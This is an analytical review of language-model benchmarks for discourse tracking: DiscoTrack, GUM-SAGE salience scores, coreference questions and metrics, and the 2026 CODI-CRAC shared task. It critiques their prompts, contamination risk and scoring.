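Two human annotators and the models were tested on the same 30 randomly chosen English items per task, and the annotators beat every model on every task. The gap was especially wide in bridging, where Bu and colleagues describe GPT-5's few-shot scores for detecting anaphors and finding antecedents as almost half the human scores.

Even large gaps are uncertain with so few items. If a person gets 24 of 30 right and a model gets 16, their scores are 80% and 53%, a gap of 27 points. But the margins of error overlap, running from about 63% to 90% for the person and from 36% to 70% for the model.

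People beat the best model on all 11 tasks, and that consistency is better evidence than the size of any one gap. If people and the model were equally good, this would happen about once in 2,000 tries. The same two people did every task, so the tasks aren't fully independent and the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The test compared models only with two people following the benchmark's rules in English, so it doesn't show how an ordinary reader would do, or how people compare with models in the other 11 languages.

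### What the prompts leave out

The people may have known the rules better than the models did. Under DiscoTrack's rules, pronouns count as mentions, but the printed prompt for the counting task asks how many times the text mentions the entity and tells the model to ignore speaker labels, without mentioning pronouns. A model that counted only uses of the name would be giving a reasonable answer. Bu and colleagues write that their prompts explain which forms of a name are acceptable, but the printed prompt for the most-mentioned entity doesn't. The prompt for the three most salient entities doesn't say that there should be three.

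Bu and colleagues call their prompts naive and expect better ones to raise the scores. They didn't ask models to reason step by step or suggest methods such as counting an entity's mentions in each sentence and adding up the counts. They note that GPT-5 may do something like this internally.

Li and Carenini's results give some idea of how much extra reasoning might help. They ran GPT-5-mini on the DISRPT relations at low and high reasoning effort. Scores rose by 2.1 to 9.5 points under all six theories of discourse in the data, but the highest was only 56.8%. On many of their other tasks, longer reasoning made the model wordier without making it more accurate.

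The newest model in the DiscoTrack results is GPT-5. The closest evidence about a 2026 model comes from Levine and Zeldes, who tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the GUMBridge test set in May 2026. Gemini found the right antecedent for 56.7% of bridging anaphors, compared with GPT-5's 39.0% in DiscoTrack. Part of that improvement could come from the method, since Levine and Zeldes gave the model examples and only a short stretch of preceding text, and used a separate program to match its answers to phrases in the text. Gemini's score is still well below the 84% accuracy annotators reached when choosing antecedents, so the task probably remains hard for newer models.

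### Whether the models had seen the answers

A benchmark built from public corpora risks contamination, meaning that a model may have been trained on the test material. Bu and colleagues argue that this is unlikely. They say that GUMBridge and the 2025 DISRPT data appeared after the models' training ended, and that the models' modest scores suggest they hadn't memorised the answers.

The argument from dates is strong for bridging but weaker for coreference and relations, because versions of those annotations were already online. The public edition of an earlier release, *Coreference in Universal Dependencies 1.2 (CorefUD 1.2)*, contained 21 datasets in 15 languages. *DISRPT*, a 2024 description of the relation data, covers about 250,000 labelled relations and reports that the benchmark is available on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers could easily collect training data. The 17 labels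 are new, but a model that had seen an older label such as "cause" for the same two sentences would have had a strong hint about the new one.

Low scores rule out wholesale memorisation but not partial exposure. Li and Carenini, whose benchmark also draws on public corpora, acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a commercial model is reasoning or recalling its training data. Any contamination would have inflated the scores, so the models' real ability may be lower than their results suggest. High scores from models trained after October 2025 will be harder to trust because DiscoTrack itself is now public.

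### How long the texts are

Bu and colleagues describe discourse tracking as combining information across long documents, but their texts are short compared with those in the previous section. GUM documents average about 990 words, or perhaps 1,300 tokens, around a hundredth of the length of the larger Oolong inputs. Many of the texts in other languages are even shorter, with CorefUD documents averaging about 340 words in Spanish and about 295 in Polish.

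Short texts make low scores easier to interpret. A model that can find a sentence in 128,000 tokens will not overlook one in two pages, so GPT-5's errors on DiscoTrack must come from something other than search. But a good score on short texts wouldn't show that a model could keep track of the characters in a novel.

Several tasks need much less than the whole document. Marking connectives requires reading only one sentence, and the printed prompt for naming relations gives only the two stretches of text and the sentences containing them. Bridging is mostly local too. Levine and Zeldes found that over 90% of antecedents in GUMBridge's training and development data were within 150 tokens of the anaphor. Li and Carenini criticise DiscoTrack for mainly targeting local phenomena such as entities. Their criticism is fair for these tasks but not for salience or counting, since a model can't tell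 how often a text mentions someone without reading to the end.

The same method would work on longer texts that have been annotated. The newest release of CorefUD includes nine excerpts from Dutch novels, which average about 11,500 words. One entity in these excerpts is mentioned 780 times.

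## Ranking entities by importance

In two of DiscoTrack's tasks, a model must identify the most important entities in a text. Writers almost never state which entities these are, so the model can't copy the answer from the text. The people who prepare the correct answers can't either, so they need evidence of importance from outside the text.

### Where the correct answers come from

The most direct method is to ask people. Dojchinovski and colleagues did this with online workers in 2016, but they had to discard nearly 20% of the labels as untrustworthy, and agreement was only about 63%. *GUM-SAGE* (Lin and Zeldes, 2025) uses Albert Einstein's Wikipedia article to show why people disagree. Readers would easily agree that Niels Bohr, who comes up 11 times, matters more to the article than Einstein's uncle Jakob, who comes up only briefly, but many other comparisons are much closer.

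Some researchers have instead inferred importance from data that people produce for other reasons. Gamon and colleagues (2013) used clicks, reasoning that people who search the web for an entity will click on pages where it is important. Wu and colleagues (2020) used the links and category labels that writers add to online articles. Neither method seems likely to work for a recorded conversation or a novel.

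Dunietz and Gillick (2014) took *New York Times* articles that already had abstracts and counted an entity as salient if the abstract mentioned it. The reasoning is that a summary has little room, so its writer will keep the entities that matter. The method works for any text that someone can summarise, but the newspaper's abstracts covered only news and followed no consistent rules about length or style.

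Lin and Zeldes dealt with both problems in a 2024 dataset called GUMsley, which uses one expert-written summary for each document in 12 genres of the GUM corpus. Agreement about which entities a summary mentions was over 97%. But GUMsley's labels are only yes or no, and each depends on a single writer's summary. Bohr would get the same label as uncle Jakob if the writer happened to leave him out.

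### Prominence from one sentence to the next

Linguists also use "salience" in a more local sense, for how prominent an entity is at one moment in a text. The best-known account is centering theory, which Barbara Grosz, Aravind Joshi and Scott Weinstein set out in 1995. It ranks the entities in each sentence. In the version described in *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (Zeldes and Lin, 2025), pronouns outrank other expressions, subjects outrank objects, which outrank everything else, and the earlier mention wins a tie. The next sentence will most likely refer back to the highest-ranked entity, often with a pronoun.

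An example adapted from the 1995 paper is "Susan gave Betsy a pet hamster. She asked whether Betsy liked the gift." Susan ranks first because she is the subject of the first sentence, followed by Betsy and then the hamster. The theory predicts that "She" refers to Susan, and readers agree. The ranking is a default that knowledge of the world can override. In "Kim pushed Mary. She fell", Kim ranks first, but readers take "She" to mean Mary because they know that a push can make someone fall.

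These ranks only compare entities within a single sentence, so they don't show which entities matter in the document as a whole. Zeldes and Lin give an example from a minister's speech, "the administration asked me for a job description". The administration is the subject, but none of the five summaries of the speech mentions it, while all five mention the minister, who is only the indirect object.

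Zeldes and Lin tested how well the local cues predict an entity's importance in the whole document, using GUM texts with five summaries each. Subjects scored well above average, but possessors, indirect objects and people addressed by name scored higher, mainly because those roles nearly always belong to people. When they combined all the cues in one model, grammatical role was among the weakest. The strongest was how evenly an entity's mentions are spread through the document, followed by cues such as the number of mentions. Centering was more useful when they pooled it over the whole text. The fourth most useful cue was whether an entity ever takes part in a smooth link between two sentences.

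An entity's importance also depends on the document's genre. A travel guide in the corpus includes the sentence "Oakland nurtured novelists Amy Tan and Maya Angelou". All five summaries of the guide mention Oakland, and none mention the novelists. In a biography of Tan that included the same sentence, Tan would probably rank above Oakland. A reader who saw only that sentence couldn't tell which entity was more important, so ranking entities passes the single-sentence check.

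### Five summaries and a score from 0 to 5

GUM-SAGE, which covers 213 documents, replaces GUMsley's yes-or-no labels with scores that count how many of five summaries mention an entity. DiscoTrack uses these scores. Counting across summaries is an older idea. According to *Not Worth Mentioning?* (Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine, 2026), Nenkova and Passonneau showed in 2004 that statements found in several reference summaries should take priority when researchers evaluate a system's summary.

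Each GUM-SAGE summary is one sentence of at most 380 characters. It has to serve as a substitute for reading the text and concentrate on who did what to whom, adding when, where and how if there is room. Suppose five people summarise Kim and Mary's story like this:

1. Mary fell when Kim pushed her, and the school nurse came.
2. After Kim pushed Mary, Jamie called the school.
3. Mary fell, and a nurse came to help her.
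4. Kim pushed Mary, so Jamie got help from the school nurse.
5. A nurse came to Mary after Kim pushed her.

Someone then checks which summaries mention each of the story's entities. A pronoun or a different description counts as a mention if it refers to the same entity.

| Entity | Summaries that mention it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| Kim | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 |
| The nurse | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
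| The school | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| Jamie | 2, 4 | 2 |

In a real document from the dataset, a Greek court scores 5 and Zeus scores 1.

People find it easy to check whether a summary mentions an entity. In their companion study, Zeldes and Lin had annotators judge 3,283 entities against 24 summaries, and the annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.978. The kappa doesn't measure whether different people would put the same entities in their summaries, and the scores suggest that they often wouldn't.

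An average GUM-SAGE document has about 150 entities, and its five summaries together mention about 21 of them. Only about three of those 21 appear in all five summaries, and about 14 appear in just one or two. Summary writers agree on a small core of entities to mention and on the large majority to leave out. *Expect the Unexpected?* (Lin and Zeldes, 2026) reports that about 84.5% of entities score 0 in a later release covering 16 genres. For entities between these two groups, a score can depend on one person's choice. In the example, Mary outranks Kim only because the third writer left Kim out.

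In GUM-SAGE, 48 documents have five human-written summaries each. The other 165 documents each have one human-written summary and four written by language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B). Lin and Zeldes kept the 48 for developing and testing systems, so their own evaluation relies on human summaries.

### Systems that predict the scores

Lin and Zeldes gave several models the documents alone and asked them to list the salient entities with a score from 1 to 5. They compared this with a less direct method, in which models write five summaries of each document and a program counts how many summaries mention each entity. The program is either Stanza, an automatic coreference system, or an ensemble that combines matches from Stanza, GPT-4o and simple word matching with information such as genre.

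The table's first results column gives Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted order of entities and the order from the human summaries. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The other columns give F1 for finding the highest-scoring entities.

| System | Rank correlation | F1, entities scoring 5 | F1, entities scoring 3 to 5 |
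|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Five summaries, matched by Stanza | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Five summaries, matched by the ensemble | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

A baseline that gives higher scores to entities that appear earlier in the document had a correlation of 0.15, and the models that answered directly did only a little better.

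Summarising and counting ranked entities much better than asking a model for a ranking. This is unsurprising, because the method repeats the procedure that produced the correct scores and draws on five summaries, whereas each direct answer came from one model. The result doesn't show that GPT-4o misjudges importance in general, since its zero-shot choices were the most precise for the few entities that score 5. About 54% of those choices were right, compared with 24% for the ensemble, although the ensemble found twice as many of the entities in that group.

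GPT-4o was weaker at the low end of the scale, where it often gave a 3 or 4 to entities that only one or two summaries mention. Lin and Zeldes capped its answers at 300 tokens, which may have cut some lists short, especially for how-to guides, whose summaries mention about 41 entities per document. All these models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

### DiscoTrack's two salience tasks

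In the first task, a model reads a whole document and answers the question, "Which are the most salient entities in the text?" In the second, it chooses the more salient of two named entities. Neither prompt defines "salient". The most salient entity could reasonably be the one mentioned most often, the most striking one, or the one a linguist would call prominent in a particular sentence. The benchmark bases salience on summaries, which is probably not the first meaning that would occur to anyone.

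For the first task, the correct answer is any three entities with the highest scores, which in the example above are Mary, Kim and the nurse. Ties make the rule looser. If two entities in a document score 5 and three score 4, Bu and colleagues accept any three of the five. A model could therefore get full marks by naming the three that score 4 and leaving out both entities that every summary mentions.

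Many documents probably have fewer than three entities with the top score of 5. Judging by the GUM-SAGE figures, an average academic article has between one and two, and an average biography or short story has about two. The accepted answers for such documents have to include entities with lower scores.

| Model | Top three, zero-shot | Top three, few-shot | More salient of two, zero-shot | More salient of two, few-shot |
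|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-XL | 23.3 | 4.8 | 54.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 35.1 | 41.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | 38.6 | 39.5 | 52.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.6 | 43.2 | 52.6 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 67.8 |

GPT-5's 59.3% on the first task is evidently the share of names it got right, not the share of documents in which it got all three right. The unrounded score, 59.26%, matches 368 of the 621 names required across the task's 207 documents, but 59.26% of 207 documents would be 122.67, which isn't a whole number. Every other score in those two columns also fits a whole number of names. GPT-5 therefore got an average of about 1.8 of the three names right per document.

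On the second task, all five models scored between 52.2% and 54.2% without examples, close to guessing. GPT-5 got the same score as mT0-XL, a much weaker model, so the question itself is a likely reason for the low scores. A few worked examples raised both OpenAI models' scores by about 14 points, as we would expect if the examples showed them what "salient" meant. GPT-5 scored 67.8% with examples, with a margin of error from about 64% to 72%, which is clearly better than guessing.

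Some of the remaining errors are probably weak evidence about GPT-5's ability. The pairs leave out entities with a score of 0, so many pairs come from the part of the scale where summary writers disagree. If a pair's scores are 2 and 1, one more mention of the lower-scored entity in one summary would produce a tie. GPT-5 may also have done better on the top-three task because most of a document's entities are obviously unimportant, and avoiding them raises a model's score on that task.

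The larger edition of GUM that Zeldes and Lin describe has five human-written summaries for only 64 of its 255 documents. If DiscoTrack's 207 questions come from 207 different GUM documents, then at least two thirds of the correct answers depend on four model-written summaries and one human-written summary. People checked and corrected the model-written summaries, but most of their content had already come from the models.

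### Do models choose what people would choose?

It therefore matters whether models and people find the same things important. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, studied the order in which models drop information as summaries get shorter. They worked with topics rather than entities, in four kinds of text: abstracts of medical trials, parts of papers on computational linguistics and astrophysics, and transcripts of meetings. The method has four steps:

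1. Thirteen models summarise each document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words.
2. A model generates questions that documents of that kind usually answer, such as what treatment a trial tested.
3. Another model answers each question from the full document and splits the answer into separate claims.
4. A program checks what share of those claims each summary supports. A question that even a 10-word summary answers is about something the model treats as important.

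When a model repeated the process, its rankings correlated at an average of 0.98. This is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because summaries made by selecting text at random reached 0.92, and averaging scores over 90 to 200 documents cancels out most of the variation between runs. Agreement on individual claims is better evidence. A model's repeated runs agreed on these at roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

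Trienes and colleagues also asked models to rate the importance of each question directly. The ratings varied much more from run to run, and their average correlation with the models' own summaries was only 0.33. This fits the GUM-SAGE result, where models' summaries gave a better ranking than their direct answers.

Eighteen experts rated the same questions, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the rankings from the models' summaries, at an average of 0.24, barely above the 0.22 for random text. The models' direct ratings did somewhat better, at 0.32, with GPT-4o reaching 0.53. But the experts also disagreed with one another, and a model can hardly match their ranking when they don't share one. The correlation between experts was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for medical trials, but only 0.26 for the linguistics papers and 0.16 for astrophysics. The experts also rated questions for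 a whole type of document, with one example answer to look at, rather than judging what mattered in a particular text.

*Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) found much closer agreement by using passages that people had highlighted for their own purposes. Models ranked the sentences in 120 web documents by importance and kept the top fifth. Each document had highlights from at least 12 readers. Readers tend to highlight early and long sentences, so a model could seem to agree with them just by favouring those. To prevent this, Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared each highlighted sentence with others of similar position and length in the same document.

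GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the highlighted sentences and 19.9% of the comparison sentences. Nakayashiki and Watanabe also tested how well one reader's highlights predict everyone else's, using a randomly chosen reader for each document. On the 92 documents that allowed the comparison, the advantage for highlighted sentences over similar ones was 0.182 for the single reader, 0.184 for GPT-5.4 and 0.230 for Claude Opus 5. These results show that current models can be about as good as a single reader, but not that Claude is better than a person, because the margins of error are wide and each document's result for the reader depends on one person.

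A word-counting method from 1958 achieved about half of GPT-5.4's advantage, so some of what readers choose is easy to predict. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Asking which sentences were important to keep gave an advantage of 0.158, but asking which ones a typical reader would highlight gave only 0.074. If two reasonable phrasings can differ this much, leaving "salient" undefined could easily lower a model's DiscoTrack score by many points.

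Nakayashiki and Watanabe leave the conflict with Trienes and colleagues' findings unresolved, noting that the two studies used different human evidence, prompts and controls. Their study is the closer parallel to DiscoTrack because it concerns what mattered in particular documents and tests newer models. However, its human evidence comes from users of one highlighting service, and it ranks sentences rather than entities.

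Models' choices may still differ from people's in systematic ways. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models. They used a program to match each sentence to the chapters it described, which had an F1 of 80% on a test set. The models gave more weight than people did to the ends of the novels and named fewer people and other entities. GPT-5.4's summaries had about 7.0 named entities per hundred words, compared with 8.9 in the human ones, though GPT-5.4's average includes summaries it wrote from the title alone. Either difference would change scores that come from counting mentions in summaries. The effect is probably smaller for GUM's short documents, where a summary is one sentence long.

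### What a summary score measures

GUM-SAGE measures what summary writers choose to mention, which may differ from what is important. One interview in the corpus mentions the news site Wikinews only in its heading, but two of the five summaries include it, probably because people summarising an interview tend to report who interviewed whom. The summary instructions have a similar effect, because writers with room for "when" and "where" will add a date or place that hardly matters to the text.

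Zeldes and Lin acknowledge that it is easier to include an unimportant entity in a summary than to leave out an essential one, but they argue that five writers are unlikely to include the same unimportant entity. This argument is strong for entities with a score of 5 and weak for those with a score of 1 or 2. It also assumes that the writers choose independently, and four models trained on similar text may share habits that four people wouldn't.

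Stronger evidence comes from other annotators who, without seeing any summaries, had marked which parts of each GUM text are central and which are supporting detail. Entities that first appear in the central parts tend to have higher scores. The correlation is modest (about 0.24), but it would be hard to explain if the scores recorded only the habits of summary writers. The scores correlate much more strongly with how evenly an entity's mentions are spread. That is also reassuring, but it means a model could rank entities fairly well without judging importance at all.

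Importance also depends on what the reader wants to know. A head teacher reading about Kim and Mary would care most about Kim, while a doctor would care most about Mary. Zeldes and Lin accept that summaries written for a special purpose would produce different scores, and claim only that new general-purpose summaries would give similar results. For general-purpose summaries, "what a short retelling can't leave out" is a reasonable definition of importance, but a model needs to be told to use it.

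The same data could support a fairer test, with a prompt that defines salience and only pairs of entities whose scores differ by at least two points. For the 64 documents with five human-written summaries, researchers could also measure how well one person's summary predicts the choices of the other four, as Nakayashiki and Watanabe did with highlights. If one person's summary predicted the more salient entity in only 75% of pairs, GPT-5's 67.8% would be much closer to human performance than a comparison with 100% suggests.

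## Linking every mention of the same entity

To tell how often a text returns to Mary, a reader must recognise that "She" means Mary. Researchers test this ability either by asking questions whose answers depend on the links between mentions, or by having a system group all the mentions in a text by entity and scoring the groups. DiscoTrack uses questions because Bu and colleagues consider the grouping task unnatural for a language model. Both methods test only which mentions belong together. Tracking what happens to an entity, such as where an object has moved, is a separate problem.

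### DiscoTrack's three questions

The first question is "Which entity is mentioned the most times in the text?" A model has to find the mentions, link them and compare the totals, but the totals don't have to be exact. If a text mentions Mary 40 times and Kim 12 times, a model that misses half of Mary's mentions will still give the right answer.

The second question asks exactly how many times a text mentions a given entity. The sentence "Kim said she liked to take photos of herself with her cat" mentions Kim 4 times, as "Kim", "she", "herself" and "her". The "her" is easy to miss because it is part of "her cat", which is a mention of the cat. Bu and her co-authors chose entities with 1 to 20 mentions and spread the correct answers evenly over that range.

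The third question is whether two marked mentions in a text refer to the same entity. In one item, a speaker describes "mass strikes all around the world" in countries where "we wouldn't expect it". The marked mentions are the strikes and "it", and the correct answer is yes. In another, a writer reports that "These themes" fall under two broad categories and then names the categories. The themes and the categories are closely related but different, so the correct answer is no.

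The "no" items use the wrong antecedents that Stanza rated most likely, so a model can rarely answer them correctly just by matching words or picking the nearest noun. But the items are hardest for systems with the same weaknesses as Stanza, so a model may score well partly because it makes different mistakes. Some items are also open to dispute. In the example about strikes, a reader could reasonably take the singular "it" to mean the unrest in general.

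The table gives scores from October 2025, averaged over eight languages except for the counting error, which is for English.

| | Most-mentioned entity | Exact count | Counting error (English) | Same entity or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, zero-shot | 38.7% | 8.8% | 7.5 | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, few-shot | 41.5% | 8.1% | 8.0 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 41.6% | 8.1% | 8.3 | 60.7% |
| GPT-5, few-shot | 36.0% | 8.1% | 8.1 | 73.2% |
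| Random or fixed answer | about 3% | 5% | 5.8 | 50% |

Bu and colleagues report a zero-shot average of 34.5% for GPT-5 on the question about the most-mentioned entity, but their scores for the eight languages average 41.6%. Using the corrected average, worked examples lowered GPT-5's score by more than five points instead of raising it slightly. Scores fell in six of the eight languages, and the largest drop was in Czech, from 70.4% to 45.8%. With examples, GPT-5 did worse on this question than GPT-4o mini.

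GPT-4o mini also did better on the English pairs, scoring 81.6% against GPT-5's 75.4%. Both models answered the same 500 items, so the six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Scores on these questions aren't closely tied to general ability.

### What a wrong count reveals

The counting error in the table is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between each answer and the correct count. GPT-5's error of 8.1 is large for counts that run from 1 to 20, since always answering "10" would give an error of only 5.8.

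In Russian and Spanish, GPT-5 did worse than mT0-XL, the weakest model in the study. With examples, mT0-XL had root-mean-square errors of 5.5 and 5.6 in those languages, compared with 7.7 and 9.8 for GPT-5. mT0-XL probably did better by giving middling answers, because squaring the differences gives a few large errors heavy weight. For example, three answers that are off by one and a fourth that is off by 16 have a root-mean-square error of about 8.

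A model could also make a large error by consistently misreading the question, since the prompt doesn't mention pronouns. If it counted exactly a third of each entity's mentions, its error on evenly spread counts would be 8.0, almost the same as GPT-5's. A model that counts only names and a few descriptions could plausibly count about a third. In the multilingual test data that Novák and colleagues describe, which overlaps with DiscoTrack's sources, 37% of the mentions of repeated entities are built on a pronoun and only 15% on a proper name. But this explanation remains a guess, because the published error doesn't show whether GPT-5's answers were too low or too high. Comparing its average answer with the average correct count would show which.

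Small differences in annotation rules can't explain an error this large. Counting "the company's president" as a mention of Victoria Chen changes her total by one. Only a rule that excludes a whole class of mentions, such as pronouns, would change most totals by a lot.

A wrong total can therefore mean that the model missed a mention, included one that belongs to somebody else, applied a different rule about what counts, or added incorrectly. A correct total doesn't prove much either, because a model that misses one of Kim's pronouns and wrongly includes one of Mary's will still get Kim's total right. Researchers could separate these cases by asking the model to list the mentions before counting them, then comparing the list with the gold annotation.

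Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, argues that coreference benchmarks use competing definitions of coreference and sometimes rank the same models differently, and concludes that results on one benchmark often fail to generalise. This problem affects DiscoTrack's pair questions less than its counting questions, because the pair questions mark the two mentions for the model, which then has to guess fewer of the benchmark's rules. GPT-5's 73% on the pair questions is therefore better evidence of how well it recognises which mentions refer to the same entity than its 8% on the counting questions.

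### The French pairs

The pair scores need the same care, because about 94% of the French items almost certainly have the same correct answer. Aya-Expanse got 469 of the 500 French items right (93.8%), while mT0-XL, when given examples, got 30 right (6.0%). The two counts add up to 499, which is what we would expect if each model gave one fixed answer and the two answers were opposite. On balanced items, a model that gives one fixed answer would score about 50%, and both models scored about that in English, Czech and Russian.

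The skew explains the scores of models that ignore the text, but it isn't enough to explain GPT-5's score of 19.6% when given no examples, because a model that judged each pair well would score highly whatever the mix of answers. GPT-5 got 98 items right, and at most 31 of those could have been items with the rarer answer, so it gave the common answer on only 67 to 98 of the 469 items where that answer was correct, or 14% to 21%.

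The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 heavily favored one answer and most French items had the other. The Czech items appear to be balanced, and GPT-5 scored 60.4% on them without examples. A model could get that score by being right on every item with one answer and on only 21% of those with the other. With the same accuracy on each answer, it would score about 26% on the French mix, not far from GPT-5's 19.6%. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the Czech score is also compatible with errors spread evenly over both answers. The published scores also don't show whether the common French answer is yes or no. If it is yes, GPT-5 was too reluctant to link mentions, and if it is no, it too readily linked them to plausible but wrong antecedents.

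Excluding French, worked examples raise GPT-5's average on the pairs from 66.6% to 72.9%. German may also be skewed, in the opposite direction. Aya scored 21.2% in German with examples, on only 104 items. If Aya was again giving the same answer every time, the opposite answer would be right 79% of the time, and GPT-5's 80.8% in German would be hardly better than always giving that answer. Reporting accuracy separately for the "yes" and "no" items would remove the problem in every language.

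### Scoring a complete set of links

The older way of testing coreference requires a system to find all the mentions in a text and group them by entity. Researchers usually evaluate the groups with the CoNLL score, named after the conference whose competitions made it standard. It is the average of three F1 scores, MUC, B-cubed and CEAF-e, which measure links, mentions and entities respectively.

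Suppose a text has five mentions. Mentions a, b and c refer to Mary, and d and e refer to Kim. The gold annotation is {a, b, c}, {d, e}. A system wrongly links c, a pronoun for Mary, to Kim, so its output is {a, b}, {c, d, e}.

**MUC** counts links. Joining three mentions takes two links and joining two takes one, so the gold annotation has three links. The system keeps a and b together but separates c from them, so it preserves one of Mary's two links, along with Kim's only link. Recall is therefore 2/3. The system's output also has three links, two of which match the gold annotation, so precision is also 2/3 and F1 is 0.67.

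**B-cubed** computes recall and precision for each mention, then averages each across mentions. A mention's recall is the share of its gold group that the system put in the same group as that mention. Recall is 2/3 for a and b, 1/3 for c, and 1 for d and e, which averages 0.73. A mention's precision is the share of its system group that is also in its gold group. Precision is 1 for a and b, 1/3 for c, and 2/3 for d and e, which also averages 0.73. F1 is therefore 0.73.

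**CEAF-e** pairs each gold entity with at most one of the system's entities, choosing the pairing with the greatest total overlap. The overlap between two groups is twice the number of shared mentions divided by the sum of their sizes. Mary's gold group shares two mentions with {a, b}, and Kim's shares two with {c, d, e}, so each pair scores 4/5, for a total of 1.6. Dividing the total by the number of gold entities gives recall, and dividing it by the number of system entities gives precision. There are two of each, so recall, precision and F1 are all 0.80.

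The CoNLL score is the mean of 0.67, 0.73 and 0.80, which is 0.73. The table compares this output with two others and shows the answer to DiscoTrack's counting question that follows from each, assuming that a is the name "Mary" and d is the name "Kim".

| System's output | MUC | B-cubed | CEAF-e | CoNLL | Mary's count (correct: 3) | Kim's count (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {c, d, e} | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 2 | 3 |
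| {a, b, e}, {c, d} | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 3 | 2 |
| {a, b, c, d, e} | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 5 | 5 |

The first system loses about a quarter of the CoNLL score and all the credit for counting because it misplaces one pronoun. The same error would also make it name Kim as the most-mentioned entity. The second system swaps a pronoun between the two people and gets both counts right, although its groups are much worse. DiscoTrack's questions and the CoNLL score can therefore rank two systems in opposite orders.

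The third system treats everybody as one person. It gets the highest MUC score of the three systems because merging two entities adds only one false link, however large the entities are. It gets the lowest CEAF-e score because its single group can match only one of the two gold entities. Averaging the three measures limits the effect of any one measure's faults, but the average can still be high when one of the scores is very low.

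### The 2026 competition

The largest recent comparison of full coreference systems is the shared task that Novák and colleagues ran for the 2026 CODI-CRAC workshop. Eight teams entered ten systems. The data came from CorefUD 1.4, the newest release of the collection that supplied DiscoTrack's entity questions. This release has 29 public datasets in 19 languages. The organisers used 27 of the datasets and left out two very small ones, whose erratic scores had distorted earlier averages.

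Each system had to find the mentions and group them. A system's final score is the average of its CoNLL scores over the 27 datasets, so a small Latin collection counts as much as a large Czech one. Entities mentioned only once in a text don't count. A system gets credit for finding a mention if it identifies the head, the main word of the phrase, such as "nurse" in "the school nurse". The table leaves out four of the entries.

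| System | How it works | CoNLL score |
|---|---|---|
| CorPipeEnsemble | Seven copies of an encoder-based model | 77.1 |
| CorPipeXXL | One encoder-based model | 76.2 |
| LLM-LatticeNLP | Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 74.3 |
| LLM-UWB | Gemma 3 27B and smaller models, fine-tuned | 73.8 |
| Stanza | Encoder-based model | 67.0 |
| Organisers' baseline | Encoder-based model, design unchanged for four years | 54.5 |
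| LLM-Landcore | Claude Haiku 4.5, few-shot | 46.2 |

An encoder-based system turns a text's words into lists of numbers and uses them to make decisions. CorPipe, for example, first marks the words that belong to mentions and then chooses the most likely antecedent for each. The language models instead reproduce the text with a tag beside each mention. Fine-tuning means further training on labelled examples, here the competition's training data. Gemma is a family of models from Google that anyone can download.

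The best fine-tuned language model finished less than three points behind the best encoder-based system, compared with 13 points a year earlier. The data changed between the two competitions, but both kinds of system were scored on the same data each year, so the gap probably did narrow.

The small gap depends on the organisers' main score requiring only the head word of each mention, which is all that LatticeNLP tags. When Novák and colleagues gave credit only for complete phrases, LatticeNLP's score fell to 41.8, while CorPipeEnsemble's fell only to 74.1. LatticeNLP's output is enough to work out who "she" refers to, but a program that needed the full phrase "the nurse who came from the school" couldn't use it directly.

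Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, scored eight points below the baseline. Its prompt contained detailed instructions and usually three worked examples from the relevant dataset. Novák and colleagues conclude that examples in a prompt were not enough, and that fine-tuning made the difference. But this was the competition's only entry that used prompting without fine-tuning, and it tested one small model with one kind of prompt, so it can't show how well larger models would do without fine-tuning.

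Most of Haiku's lost points came from mentions it didn't find. It found 54% of the mentions in the gold annotation, and 74% of the mentions it proposed were right. It did especially badly with the pronouns that Spanish and Polish writers leave out. Its F1 on these was 5% in Spanish, where the baseline scored more than 85%, and 7% in Polish, where the baseline scored more than 80%.

Haiku beat the baseline on five of the 27 datasets, four of them in ancient or medieval languages. The biggest difference was on the Hebrew Bible, where Haiku scored 61.4 and the baseline 31.7. That dataset has only 40 documents, which gives a system trained on labelled examples little to learn from, while a large language model was probably trained on many translations of the Bible. The Latin result is weaker evidence, because Novák and colleagues later found a fault in their conversion of the Latin data.

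CorPipeEnsemble came first on 19 datasets and CorPipeXXL on one, and a fine-tuned language model won each of the other seven. The ranking of the systems therefore depended on the dataset, a mild version of the problem Porada describes. Some of the variation comes from different annotation rules. English LitBank, for example, covers only six types of entity, while other collections cover nearly everything a text mentions. LatticeNLP's developer responded by training the model on all the datasets together and then separately on each one.

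A score of 100 isn't a realistic expectation, because human annotators disagree with each other. On OntoNotes, the most widely used English coreference benchmark, two annotators had a MUC score of 83.0 when compared with each other. CorPipeEnsemble's MUC score, averaged over the competition's datasets, was also 83. The texts are different, so this doesn't show that the system performs as well as people, but some of the choices counted as errors are probably ones on which two careful annotators would disagree.

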